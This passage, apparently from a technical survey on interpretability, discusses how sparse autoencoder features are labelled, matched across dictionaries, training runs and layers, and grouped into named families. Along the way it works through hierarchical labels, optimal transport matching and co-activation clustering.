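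Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, give more complete examples from Gemma 2 2B. Their hierarchical SAE, which is not the H-SAE described earlier, trains four dictionaries together, with widths from 2,048 to 16,384. It links each feature to the one in the next narrower dictionary with the most similar encoder direction, leaving the least similar 20% without a parent. The loss encourages a parent's contribution to equal the sum of its children's. People wrote the labels, including those in this tree about time:

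| Root | Middle level | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| General references to time (1902) | Daily timescale (2357) | Today and tonight (10732); day (11382); parts of the day, such as morning or am and pm (13334) |
| | Longer timescale (3864) | Adverbs (8273); week (11760) |

The tree is easy to follow, and it shows how a child's label can be shorter when read with its parent's. "Adverbs" would be far too broad for feature 8273 on its own, but under "Longer timescale" a reader will probably understand it as adverbs of time. But a search result showing only "Adverbs" would be misleading, so a label that relies on its parent's should always appear with it.

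Other labels fit together less well. "Tonight" names a part of the day, so it could belong to either 10732 or 13334. In a second tree, "Scientific Disciplines" is the parent of a feature for words such as "science" and "scientists", but a scientist is not a discipline. The fault in these cases may be in the labels rather than the links. Luo and colleagues warn that the labels oversimplify the features' activations and may have counterexamples.

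### Consistency checks

Luo and colleagues estimate how well each parent in their hierarchy covers its children, and how often a child is active when its parent is. They also predict that a parent is active whenever at least one child is, then count the disagreements with the parent's actual activations. The full method has a disagreement score of 21.3, compared with 29.7 without the loss that ties parents to children. They also have a language model judge, from examples of both features, whether one concept falls under the other. Their hierarchy does better on every measure than links drawn between separately trained dictionaries.

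None of this tests the labels, because the judge sees only examples. Labels for a tree should pass three further checks:

| Check | Texts needed | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The child's texts fit the parent's label | Texts that activate the child | "Scientists" under "Scientific Disciplines" |
| A sibling's texts don't fit the child's label | Texts that activate only one of the siblings | "Tonight" fits the label for parts of the day |
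| The parent's label holds without its children | Texts that activate the parent but none of its children | A parent label that describes only its most common child |

The last check matters because one child can account for most of a parent's examples. Suppose a parent is active on 1,000 tokens, and a child for "various" is active on 900 of them. Labeling the parent "the word 'various'" would fit 90% of its activations but miss the 100 that make it broader than the child.

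A parent feature often has many texts in which it is active but none of its children are. The dictionary that contains feature 3410 allows 40 first-layer features and eight second-layer features to be active per token. Each second-layer feature has only one parent, so at least 32 of the 40 active first-layer features have no active child.

Sibling labels do not always have to exclude one another. A text can mention both a day and a week, and two children can represent independent aspects of a parent, such as topic and grammar. Using texts that activate only one sibling avoids most of this problem.

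Adding exceptions to a parent's label can make its predictions more accurate but cause it to fail the checks. The child "short" should fall under "starts with S", but it no longer fits the parent's label once that label says "except 'short'". Storing the concept and its exceptions separately would help. The first check would then use only "starts with S", while a detection test would use the whole label. The exception needs a separate check on texts that activate the child but not the parent.

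### Why a mammal label became "animal"

An automated method can miss the difference between parent and child even when it optimises the label directly. Schulz and Fallows demonstrate this in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025). Instead of asking an explainer for a label, they start with a vector $\mathbf{v}$ that has one entry for every token in a language model's vocabulary. They turn it into probabilities and then into a weighted average of token embeddings:

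$$\mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{v}), \qquad \mathbf{e} = E\,\mathbf{p}.$$

Here $E$ contains the embedding of every token. The blend $\mathbf{e}$ takes the place of the label in a prompt that asks Llama 3 8B whether a particular word is an example of the concept. The whole process is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust $\mathbf{v}$ to minimise

$$L = L_{\mathrm{acc}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{ent}} L_{\mathrm{ent}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{kl}} L_{\mathrm{kl}}.$$

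The three terms penalise wrong predictions, labels spread over many tokens, and tokens that would be unnatural in the prompt.

The researchers tested this on artificial features that were either on or off. A feature for animals produced "animal" after about 500 steps. A feature for mammals also produced "animal" when they used ordinary text. After they added many animals that were not mammals, it produced "mamm", a fragment of "mammal".

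Sampling caused the failure. Each batch had equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, so mammals were common, but other animals remained rare. The label "animal" would have been wrong on only 1% of the batch if 2% of the inactive tokens had been other animals, but on 25% if half of them had been. Random negatives create the same weakness in detection tests, but here it affects how the label is generated.

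Schulz and Fallows suggest drawing equally from four groups: active and inactive tokens that the current label classifies correctly, and active and inactive tokens that it misclassifies. If the current label is "animal", the misclassified inactive tokens would be mostly other animals and would make up about a quarter of the batch. This would supply hard negatives without a list of neighbours. The researchers have not tested this method.

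Their method is still far from practical for real dictionaries. It needs a separate optimisation for every feature, and they tuned its settings case by case. It also produces only one token, which is enough for "mammal" but not for a parent's concept with a difference or an exception.

### What a fair comparison would need

No existing result directly compares hierarchical labels with isolated ones, though some come close. Luo and colleagues report label scores for their hierarchical dictionaries and ordinary ones, which differ by at most 0.015 in either direction. They also found that root features with several children scored 2.49% higher than those with one child. Both results concern isolated labels, so they measure how easy the features are to describe, not whether naming a parent improves the description. Leask and colleagues tested component labels, but they used the isolated labels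 as the answer choices, so their test doesn't compare the two.

A direct test would give the same explainer the same features in several conditions:

- the feature's own examples only
- its own examples and those of its parent and siblings
- its own examples and those of a randomly chosen parent and siblings.

The random relatives are an important control because an improvement might come from the longer prompt or from seeing any non-activating text. All labels should also have the same length limit, because otherwise a hierarchical label could have more room for useful details.

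The scoring texts should include random texts, texts that activate siblings, and texts that activate only the parent. For parents, they should also include texts on which an absorbing child activates instead of the parent. Researchers should choose these texts before anyone writes a label. They should also report scores for parents and children separately, since adding an exception to a parent's label solves a different problem from adding a distinguishing detail to a child's.

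The test would also need several hundred features. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two methods at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference across features. If $\sigma$ is 0.15 and the true improvement is 0.02, this gives 441 features. An improvement of 0.10 would need only about 18, but on random texts, where isolated labels already score well, a gain that large is unlikely.

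## Can features in different dictionaries be matched and given one name?

Training a second dictionary produces new features in a new order, so a label from the first can be reused only after someone finds the feature's counterpart. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights and found that 42% of the features matched. Other comparisons give shares from 26% to about 75%, partly because researchers define a match differently. Even closely matched features may need different labels.

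### Four measures of sameness

Two features can be alike in the direction they add, the texts that activate them, their effect on the model's output, or their labels. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the first three as cosines. For features $j$ and $k$ with decoder directions of length 1,

$$s_{\mathrm{dec}} = \mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_k, \qquad s_{\mathrm{act}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}, \qquad s_{\mathrm{out}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_j\cdot\mathbf{e}_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{e}_j\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{e}_k\rVert^2}}.$$

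Here $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the change in the model's output when researchers remove feature $j$'s contribution, and the averages run over a sample of tokens. For the fourth measure, researchers usually compare embeddings of the two labels.

Suvorikova and colleagues proved in November 2026 that decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely. Their proof uses two small examples, both with perfect reconstruction:

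- The model's activation is always $z\,\mathbf{g}$, a positive multiple of one direction. One feature covers values of $z$ up to 2 and another covers higher values. Both have the direction $\mathbf{g}$, so their decoder similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0.
- The activation is always $z(\mathbf{g}_1+\mathbf{g}_2)$, where the two directions are perpendicular. One feature adds $z\,\mathbf{g}_1$ and another adds $z\,\mathbf{g}_2$. They are always active together at the same strength, so their activation similarity is 1 and their decoder similarity is 0.

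The definitions allow these examples, but trained dictionaries are usually less extreme. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features. Among feature pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity. Decoder cosine is therefore a reasonable substitute for activation similarity when the cosine is high.

Similarity of effects depends on both the features' activations and their directions. If the rest of the model responds linearly, the similarity of effects equals the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after the later layers have transformed them. Two features that are never active together therefore score zero, even if both promote the same word. Nearly parallel directions can also have opposite effects. For example, if $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are perpendicular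 unit vectors, $\mathbf{u}+0.1\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{u}-0.1\mathbf{v}$ have a cosine of 0.98, but their effects are opposite if the later layers map $\mathbf{u}$ to zero and not $\mathbf{v}$.

Decoder cosine makes sense only when both sets of directions lie in the same space, which rules it out for models of different sizes. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) therefore used activations to match features of Gemma 2 2B with features of Gemma 2 9B.

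### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

Nearest-neighbour matching links each feature to the most similar one in the other dictionary. Several features can have the same nearest neighbour, so the matching is many-to-one. One-to-one matching uses each feature at most once. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, while a simpler greedy method repeatedly takes the most similar pair of unmatched features.

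The two one-to-one methods can produce different pairings. Suppose feature X has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with features 1 and 2, and feature Y has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 with them. The greedy method pairs X with 1 and then Y with 2, for a total similarity of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm pairs X with 2 and Y with 1, for a total of 1.6, but it leaves out the most similar pair, X and 1.

The choice between nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs has made little difference for dictionaries of the same width. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share of matched features either way. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two sets of matched features had an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical. The choice matters more when one feature has several counterparts.

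### How transport handles a split

Suppose one dictionary has a single feature S for string instruments. Another has feature B for bowed strings and feature C for plucked strings instead. Each child has the parent's strength on its own texts and is silent elsewhere. B accounts for 70% of the parent's energy, which is the average of its squared activation, and C accounts for 30%. If the parent's energy is $m$, then

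$$s_{\mathrm{act}}(S,B) = \frac{0.7m}{\sqrt{m \times 0.7m}} = \sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.84, \qquad s_{\mathrm{act}}(S,C) = \sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55.$$

The usual cut-off of 0.7 accepts B and rejects C, although everything that activates C also activates S. A child can pass this cut-off only if it has at least $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of the parent's energy. If a feature split into eleven equal parts, each part would have a similarity of only 0.30 with the original feature.

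Optimal transport avoids the all-or-nothing decision. It treats energy like sand that must move from the features of one dictionary to those of the other. Let $a_j$ and $b_k$ be the features' shares of the total energy in their own dictionaries. The transport plan $P$ minimises

$$\sum_{j,k} 2\big(1-s_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k)\big)\,P_{jk} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k P_{jk} = a_j, \quad \sum_j P_{jk} = b_k.$$

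Suvorikova and colleagues add a small entropy term that spreads the plan slightly and makes it unique. The ratio $P_{jk}/a_j$ is the fraction of feature $j$'s energy that goes to feature $k$.

| Method | Links in the example | What happens to C |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, starting from S | S to B | No link |
| Nearest neighbour, starting from the children | B to S, C to S | Same link as B |
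| One-to-one | S with B | No partner, or an unrelated one |
| Any of these, with a cut-off of 0.7 | S with B | No link |
| Transport | 70% of S to B, 30% to C | Counted as 30% of S |

The transport result partly follows from the setup, because B and C have capacity for exactly 70% and 30% of the energy. In a whole dictionary, energy from other features can also fill that capacity, so the shares may be less accurate. The children in this idealised case also have the parent's exact decoder direction, so decoder cosine would find both, but real children usually have somewhat different directions.

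Transport can also show absorption that pairwise matching misses. In the example of "starts with S" and "short", suppose that "short" makes up 10% of the parent's cases. One dictionary keeps the two features separate. In the other, the "short" feature absorbs the parent, which no longer fires on that word. Matching by activation pairs the two parents with a similarity of $\sqrt{0.9} = 0.95$ and the two "short" features with a similarity of 1.0. Both look like excellent matches, but the transport plan sends only 90% of the first parent's energy to the second parent and the other 10% to the absorbing feature. Half of the absorbing feature's energy comes from the original parent.

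Suvorikova and colleagues give a real example from two small dictionaries for a model of children's stories. Feature 21 in one and feature 13 in the other share the top tokens "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of feature 21's energy went to feature 13, but this made up only 54.76% of feature 13's energy. Labeling both "family words" would hide that feature 13 does more than feature 21. The researchers warn that these percentages don't establish that the features mean the same thing or affect the output equally.

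The shares also depend on the texts. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared stories about families with stories about animals, the shares differed significantly in 91 of 120 tests. Two features can therefore match closely in one kind of text and poorly in another.

### Across widths

Leask and colleagues match features between narrow and wide dictionaries in a method called SAE stitching. They link every pair of features with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7. They can then replace all the narrow-dictionary features in a connected group with its wide-dictionary ones, which avoids representing the same information twice. A group can contain several features from each dictionary, since a wide-dictionary feature sometimes resembles more than one narrow-dictionary feature. Such a feature may combine the narrow features' concepts, so it can't simply take the label of one of them.

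Of the 1,536 features in the wider dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the narrower one, so they could not take a label from it. One of these responds to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the narrower dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than usual for the narrower dictionary and 0.29 higher for the wider one. The feature therefore lacks a match partly because the narrower dictionary is missing some information, and partly because it arranges the same information differently.

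Peng and colleagues matched features from narrower dictionaries to wider ones and got a more encouraging result. In their dictionaries for two whole-text embedding models, about 70% of the directions at a width of 4,096 features had a match in every wider dictionary, up to 131,072 features. When they matched activations instead, the figures were 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

The two studies are compatible because most features in a narrow dictionary can reappear in a wider one that also adds many others. Even if every feature that reappeared kept its label, the labels from 4,096 features would cover only about 2% of the widest dictionary.

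Peng and colleagues explain the persistence with a theory of atomic features, a fixed set of basic concepts from which the model builds its representations. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain concept $i$, and rank concepts from most to least common. The theory guarantees that a well-trained dictionary of $m$ features recovers the concept if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_{(j)},$$

where $p_{(j)}$ is the frequency of the concept ranked $j$ and $C$ is a constant that the theory doesn't specify. The sum shrinks as the dictionary widens, so the guaranteed set can only grow. This requires suitable sparsity and concepts that can occur separately, though a second version of the theorem allows children that always occur with their parents.

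That version is the basis for the prediction that lost parents return. On word prefixes, places and biological species, average recovery at every level of the hierarchy was highest in one of the two widest dictionaries. So when sparsity is tight, the label of a parent such as the "a" feature could be right in a dictionary of 512 features, wrong at 2,048 and right again at 131,072.

Under the theory, narrow dictionaries should also contain some features that mix unrelated concepts. One feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and a question about Autobots, which are robots in the *Transformers* films. The widest dictionary has separate features for the film franchise and the electrical device. Matching the mixed feature to either one would give it too narrow a label.

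A wider dictionary offers more candidates for each match, which can inflate matching scores. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched features of image models to human-annotated concepts. The scores rose steadily as dictionaries grew from 128 to 4,096 features, even when the SAE was untrained. Chance matches are much less of a problem when features are matched by decoder cosine with a high cut-off. Among $F$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the highest cosine with a given direction is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln F/d}$. For 131,072 directions in the 3,072 dimensions of one of Peng and colleagues' models, this is about 0.09, far below a cut-off of 0.7.

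### Across training data and training runs

Peng and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, depending on the pair of collections. For comparison, at most 15% of the collections' principal components matched, with a median of 1%. Features that were common in both collections were more likely to match, as the theory predicts.

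Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of features were shared between two dictionaries trained on the same data in the same order. Each dictionary had 32,768 features and was trained on one layer of Pythia 160M. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both gave it the same counterpart in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For dictionaries of 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Agreement was lower for wider dictionaries and increased with longer training.

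The share of unmatched features fell only slowly with more runs. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. Many of these features had good labels, so a single run can miss interpretable concepts.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they measured the share of other runs that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average share was about 75%. About 52% of features returned in at least 95% of runs, which the researchers called stable, and about 10% were unstable, returning in 5% of runs or fewer. The average, rather than the stable share, should be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. It is higher probably because the dictionaries are narrower and the test uses only decoder directions, but the models and the places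 in the network also differ.

Stability depends heavily on the type of SAE. With the standard sparsity penalty, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% unstable, at about the same number of active features as TopK. However, those dictionaries explained 83% of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 89% for TopK. About 8% of TopK features remained unstable even after longer training, on 10 billion tokens.

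Unstable features partly reflect structure shared across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. Each run seems to divide the same subspace into different features. In an artificial test, the researchers gave 80 concepts general directions in a 32-dimensional space and confined another 20 to a single plane. Features for the first group reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time.

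One label for the shared region could hardly replace names for its unstable features, because in the GPT-2 dictionaries the region has an effective dimension of around 60% of the available 768, or roughly 460 dimensions. Leaving these features out of a shared naming scheme would lose fairly little. Removing them affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

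Stability also provides a check on labels. Features from SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights still received labels with high detection scores, but few of these features reappeared across runs.

### Across layers

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The total changes gradually, so similar features should appear in neighbouring layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), by Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, introduced SAE Match, which pairs features across layers using only the dictionaries' weights. Features were harder to match accurately when more than 100 were active at once. Approximating a later layer with features from earlier layers also harmed the model's predictions more than using the later layer's own dictionary did. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) extends this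 work from pairs of layers to graphs that track features through the model.

Paulo and colleagues used labels to compare layers of Gemma 2 9B. They paired features from dictionaries of about 16,000 features by applying the Hungarian algorithm to decoder directions, then embedded the labels and summed the similarity of each pair. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream had more similar labels than neighbouring MLPs, whose outputs are added to the stream. One would expect this if the pairs in the residual stream are real. The researchers suggest training wider dictionaries on fewer layers, which would also leave fewer near-duplicate features to label.

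Both results come from dictionaries in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose learned from its developers that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed, the number that fixes an SAE's starting weights. They think SAE Match's success probably depends on this. The shared seed could also have raised the agreement between labels. Repeating the label comparison with a different seed for each layer would show how much of the agreement comes from the model.

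Son and colleagues compared the two Gemma models, which differ in size, and found that their middle layers matched best. The similarity score peaked at 0.73 with one-to-one matching and 0.69 with many-to-one. Because the score compares whole sets of matched features, a high value doesn't establish that any particular pair deserves the same label.

### Do matched features receive matching labels?

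Paulo and Belrose labelled all the features in two of their Pythia dictionaries. They report that shared features tend to have similar labels, and illustrate this with five pairs. The labels below are shortened, and their detection scores are in brackets.

| Similarity of directions | Label in the first run | Label in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Adverbs that express frequency (0.94) | Adverbs indicating frequency (0.99) |
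| 0.75 | Percent symbols for proportions or rates (0.95) | A percentage symbol for a proportion (0.97) |
| 0.44 | Abbreviated places or institutions in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation marks (0.49) |
| 0.27 | Articles and other words common in legal text (0.91) | Punctuation or short words that join clauses (0.46) |
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations (0.87) | Characters inside a longer word, often not English (0.56) |

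The examples may exaggerate the contrast because the researchers chose them partly by label quality. For the two close pairs, they chose features whose labels both scored well. For the other three, they chose pairs with a good label in the first run and a poor one in the second. The table shows that a well-labelled feature can lack a counterpart, but not how often close matches have equivalent labels.

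Similar labels are also weak evidence of a match. If one run's bowed-string feature and another's plucked-string feature are both labelled "musical instruments", comparing labels will pair them. A fair test would compare the label of a feature's counterpart with the labels of the counterpart's nearest neighbours. It would also label the same feature twice from different examples, because the explainer causes some of the disagreement between labels.

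In a more direct test, a scorer would use the first feature's label to predict where its counterpart is active, with hard negatives from the counterpart's neighbours. If that label scores about as well as the counterpart's own, it can be reused. Paulo and Belrose already had labels for both dictionaries, so this test would have required only another round of scoring.

A feature's label gives some indication of whether the feature will reappear in another dictionary. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable labels and 32% of the stable ones. GPT-5 could tell stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy using only their labels. Labels for phrases and grammatical constructions are therefore better candidates for reuse than labels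 for fragments of words.

Showing that two features have the same effect may not settle whether they should share a name either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes testing whether removing matched features changes the output in the same way, and reporting the result alongside decoder cosine. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. We don't yet know whether a feature that passes also keeps its name, and the paper suggests using more detailed annotations of object parts and textures to find out.

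### Names from the model's vocabulary

A different approach is to give every dictionary the same list of possible names. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, use the model's own tokens. Each token has an embedding, the vector that represents it when it enters the model. VASAE training adds a term to the loss that pulls every decoder direction towards the nearest of these embeddings:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{recon}} - \frac{\lambda}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \max_v \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{w}_v),$$

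where $\mathbf{w}_v$ is the embedding of token $v$. After training, each feature takes the name of its nearest token, with no explainer involved.

Reconstruction was about as good as in a standard SAE for both GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Fixing the decoder directions to the token embeddings made reconstruction far worse, so the directions need some freedom to differ from the embeddings. In most GPT-2 layers, around 90% of features ended with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their token's embedding. No feature in a standard SAE did, and most were between 0.1 and 0.2. The method worked less well in deeper layers of Llama and was unstable in the last one, where activations have moved further from the input embeddings.

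The names are often not unique. In Llama's first layer, 119,016 features passed the 0.8 cut-off but had only 77,371 distinct names, so at least 35% of them share a name with another feature in the dictionary.

A shared token name doesn't guarantee a close match between dictionaries either. If two directions each have a cosine of $s$ with the same token, the cosine between them can be as low as $2s^2-1$, which is 0.28 at $s=0.8$. Both directions would need a cosine of about 0.92 with the token to guarantee 0.7 with each other. Many VASAE features are closer than that, but the cut-off alone doesn't ensure it.

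Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe a token name as a handle rather than an explanation. A feature named "located" might respond to that word, to descriptions of places in general, or to contexts in which the word is likely to come next. Researchers can start from the name, and it could help them find candidate matches without comparing every pair of features.

### What a shared name can assert

A shared name is easiest to interpret when it comes with the evidence for the match.

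| Evidence | What the name can assert | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| High decoder cosine | Both features add nearly the same vector | Whether they are active on the same texts |
| High activation similarity | Both are active on much the same texts in the sample | Other kinds of text, and effects on the output |
| Similar effects when removed | Both change the output in similar ways | Whether one description fits both sets of texts |
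| High transport share in one direction only | One feature falls largely within the other | What else the larger one responds to |
| Similar labels alone | An explainer described them in similar terms | Whether the features match at all |

For most purposes, two features would be good candidates for a shared name if they had a high decoder cosine, high activation similarity and a label that passes the swap test. Anyone planning to change the model's behaviour should also compare the features' effects, which differed among the three "references to coffee" features described earlier.

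Matched features in different dictionaries should share only their main description, because the contrasts and exceptions can change from one training run to the next even if both runs find a feature with almost the same direction. For example, the dictionaries could share the name "starts with S", but each would need its own list of exceptions.

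## How are features grouped into families, and how is a family summarised?

Researchers group features by how similar their decoder directions are, or by how often they are active together. The two methods can place the same feature in different families. A language model then usually names each family from its members' labels or from a pool of their activating texts. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test of such names. Its family labels predicted activations fairly well, though not as well as the members' own labels.

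### Neighbourhoods and clusters of decoder directions

The simplest grouping starts from one feature and lists the features whose decoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity to its own. Templeton and colleagues explored such neighbourhoods in their Claude dictionaries. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, also in San Francisco, are close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist destinations in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. The groups around an immunology feature are more distinct. They cover weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines, with legal and social immunity well apart from the rest.

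A neighbourhood is centred on one feature but has no set boundary. For example, the bridge feature's list doesn't show where "San Francisco landmarks" should stop and "places to visit" should start. Templeton and colleagues found regions with different themes around a feature for inner conflict, but no clean clusters. There, features for balancing trade-offs are near those for legal conflict and far from those for guilt and reluctance.

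Clustering algorithms set the boundaries between families. HDBSCAN groups points in dense regions and classes the rest as noise, so it doesn't force every feature into a family. On decoder directions, it classed over 90% of features as noise at every layer in dictionaries of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. In GPT-2 small, about 65% were noise even at the best layer.

The clusters HDBSCAN finds can be very easy to name. One in GPT-2's first layer has 17 features, all for compass directions such as "northern" and "southern". Another has features for days of the week and "yesterday", and a third has five features for different uses of the word "side". The automatic summary of the compass cluster omits directions and describes references to regions or areas, which would fit "the Alps" just as well.

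A simpler method links any two features whose cosine exceeds a cut-off, and treats each connected set as a family. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for Mistral 7B with a cut-off of 0.5. This method can chain dissimilar features into one family. Two features can each have a cosine just above 0.5 with a third but close to −0.5 with each other, because two angles of just under 60 degrees can add up to nearly 120.

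The same paper measures redundancy within a cluster by dividing the number of members by the number of principal components needed to capture 80% of their variance. The median was 1.67 for Mistral and 2.18 for GPT-2, where the clustering method was different. Even ten perpendicular directions would score 1.25, so the Mistral figure is only a modest sign of redundancy.

### Families from joint activation

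O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries on an OpenAI model's embeddings of more than 420,000 abstracts, from papers in astronomy and machine learning. Each embedding represents a whole abstract, so two features are active together when both apply to the same paper. The researchers built families in six steps:

1. Keep only features whose own labels predict activations well, with an F1 score and a Pearson correlation of at least 0.8.
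2. For each pair of features, count the abstracts that activate both, and divide by the number that activate feature $i$: $C^{\mathrm{norm}}_{ij} = C_{ij}/f_i$.
3. Drop all values below 0.1.
4. Build a maximum spanning tree, the strongest set of links that connects the features without forming a loop.
5. Point each link from the more common feature to the rarer one. Start from each feature that no arrow points to, and collect everything below it as a family.
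6. Remove the parents and rebuild the tree, for three rounds in all. Discard near-duplicate families, defined as those whose shared members make up more than 60% of their combined membership.

Suppose feature A (instruments) is active on 1,000 texts, B (bowed strings) on 200, C (plucked strings) on 150, and a new feature D (orchestras) on 100. A tree needs one strength per link, so the table uses the share of the rarer feature's texts on which the other feature is also active.

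| Pair | Texts in common | Strength | First round | Second round, without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 190 | 0.95 | Linked | |
| A and C | 140 | 0.93 | Linked | |
| A and D | 60 | 0.60 | Linked | |
| B and D | 40 | 0.40 | Would form a loop | Linked |
| B and C | 20 | 0.13 | Would form a loop | Linked |
| C and D | 5 | 0.05 | Too weak | Too weak |

The first round gives a sensible family, with A as the parent of B, C and D. In the second round, B becomes the parent of C and D because it is the most common feature left, even though bowed strings are not a broader category than plucked strings. The last step removes this second family because it contains three of the first family's four members. If A had many other children, the overlap would be smaller and the last step might not remove the mistaken family. The arrows are therefore much weaker evidence of a parent-child pair than the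 tests described earlier.

### How well family labels predict activations

O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-4o read the labels of a family's members and write one description, which they call a superfeature. They then sampled abstracts that strongly activated the child features and had GPT-4o use the description to predict which test abstracts would activate the family. The table gives typical scores. A family is clean if its description scores at least 0.8 on both measures.

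| Abstracts | Width of dictionary | F1 | Pearson correlation | Features in a clean family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 3,072 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 36% |
| Astronomy | 6,144 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 31% |
| Astronomy | 9,216 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 24% |
| Machine learning | 3,072 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 23% |
| Machine learning | 6,144 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 30% |
| Machine learning | 9,216 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 41% |

Every member had a correlation of at least 0.8 with its own label, so the family labels lose some accuracy, as one would expect when a short phrase has to cover five to seven features. The comparison is rough, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini made the predictions for single features. The test also did not specifically select abstracts from related families, so a label as broad as "galaxies" might have scored well.

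Most features did not belong to a clean family. O'Neill and colleagues describe the low-scoring families as mostly spurious and say that short descriptions can't capture them. Leaving such a family unnamed would be better than publishing a plausible label for it.

Families without a clear hierarchy could still have good labels. In the astronomy dictionaries, children were active with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with one another. In the widest machine-learning dictionary, the ratio was only 1.2, which suggests a set of overlapping topics rather than a parent with separate children. Yet its family labels scored higher than those of the other two machine-learning dictionaries. Across families, the rank correlation between this ratio and label quality was weak, at 0.22.

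O'Neill and colleagues also used families to adjust literature searches, by raising or lowering all of a family's features at once. Lowering a family worked better than having a language model rewrite the query, but raising one did not. They suggest that suppressing a topic means suppressing all its parts, whereas a search for a general topic need not involve every specific one. A label such as "black holes" can therefore describe a family's features accurately without being a good guide to the effect of raising them all.

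### Lobes, and the length of text that counts as "together"

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for much larger groups, which they call lobes. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and used a dictionary of about 16,000 features. Two features counted as active together if both were active anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. Of the five measures of association they tried, the phi coefficient gave groups that agreed best with decoder directions:

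$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i\,p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\;p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of blocks in which feature $i$ is active, and $p_{ij}$ is the share in which both are. The subtraction removes the overlap expected by chance. Two unrelated features that are each active in half of all blocks have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33, and so do two rare features that are each active in 1% of blocks and active together in 0.5%. The phi coefficient is 0 for the unrelated pair and 0.49 for the rare pair.

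Spectral clustering then divided the features into a chosen number of groups, or lobes, with strong links inside each lobe and weak links between lobes. With two lobes, one was for code and mathematics and the other for English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. Li and colleagues named the lobes by checking which lobe had the largest share of its features active in each type of document. These names come from the documents' sources, so errors in feature labels can't affect them.

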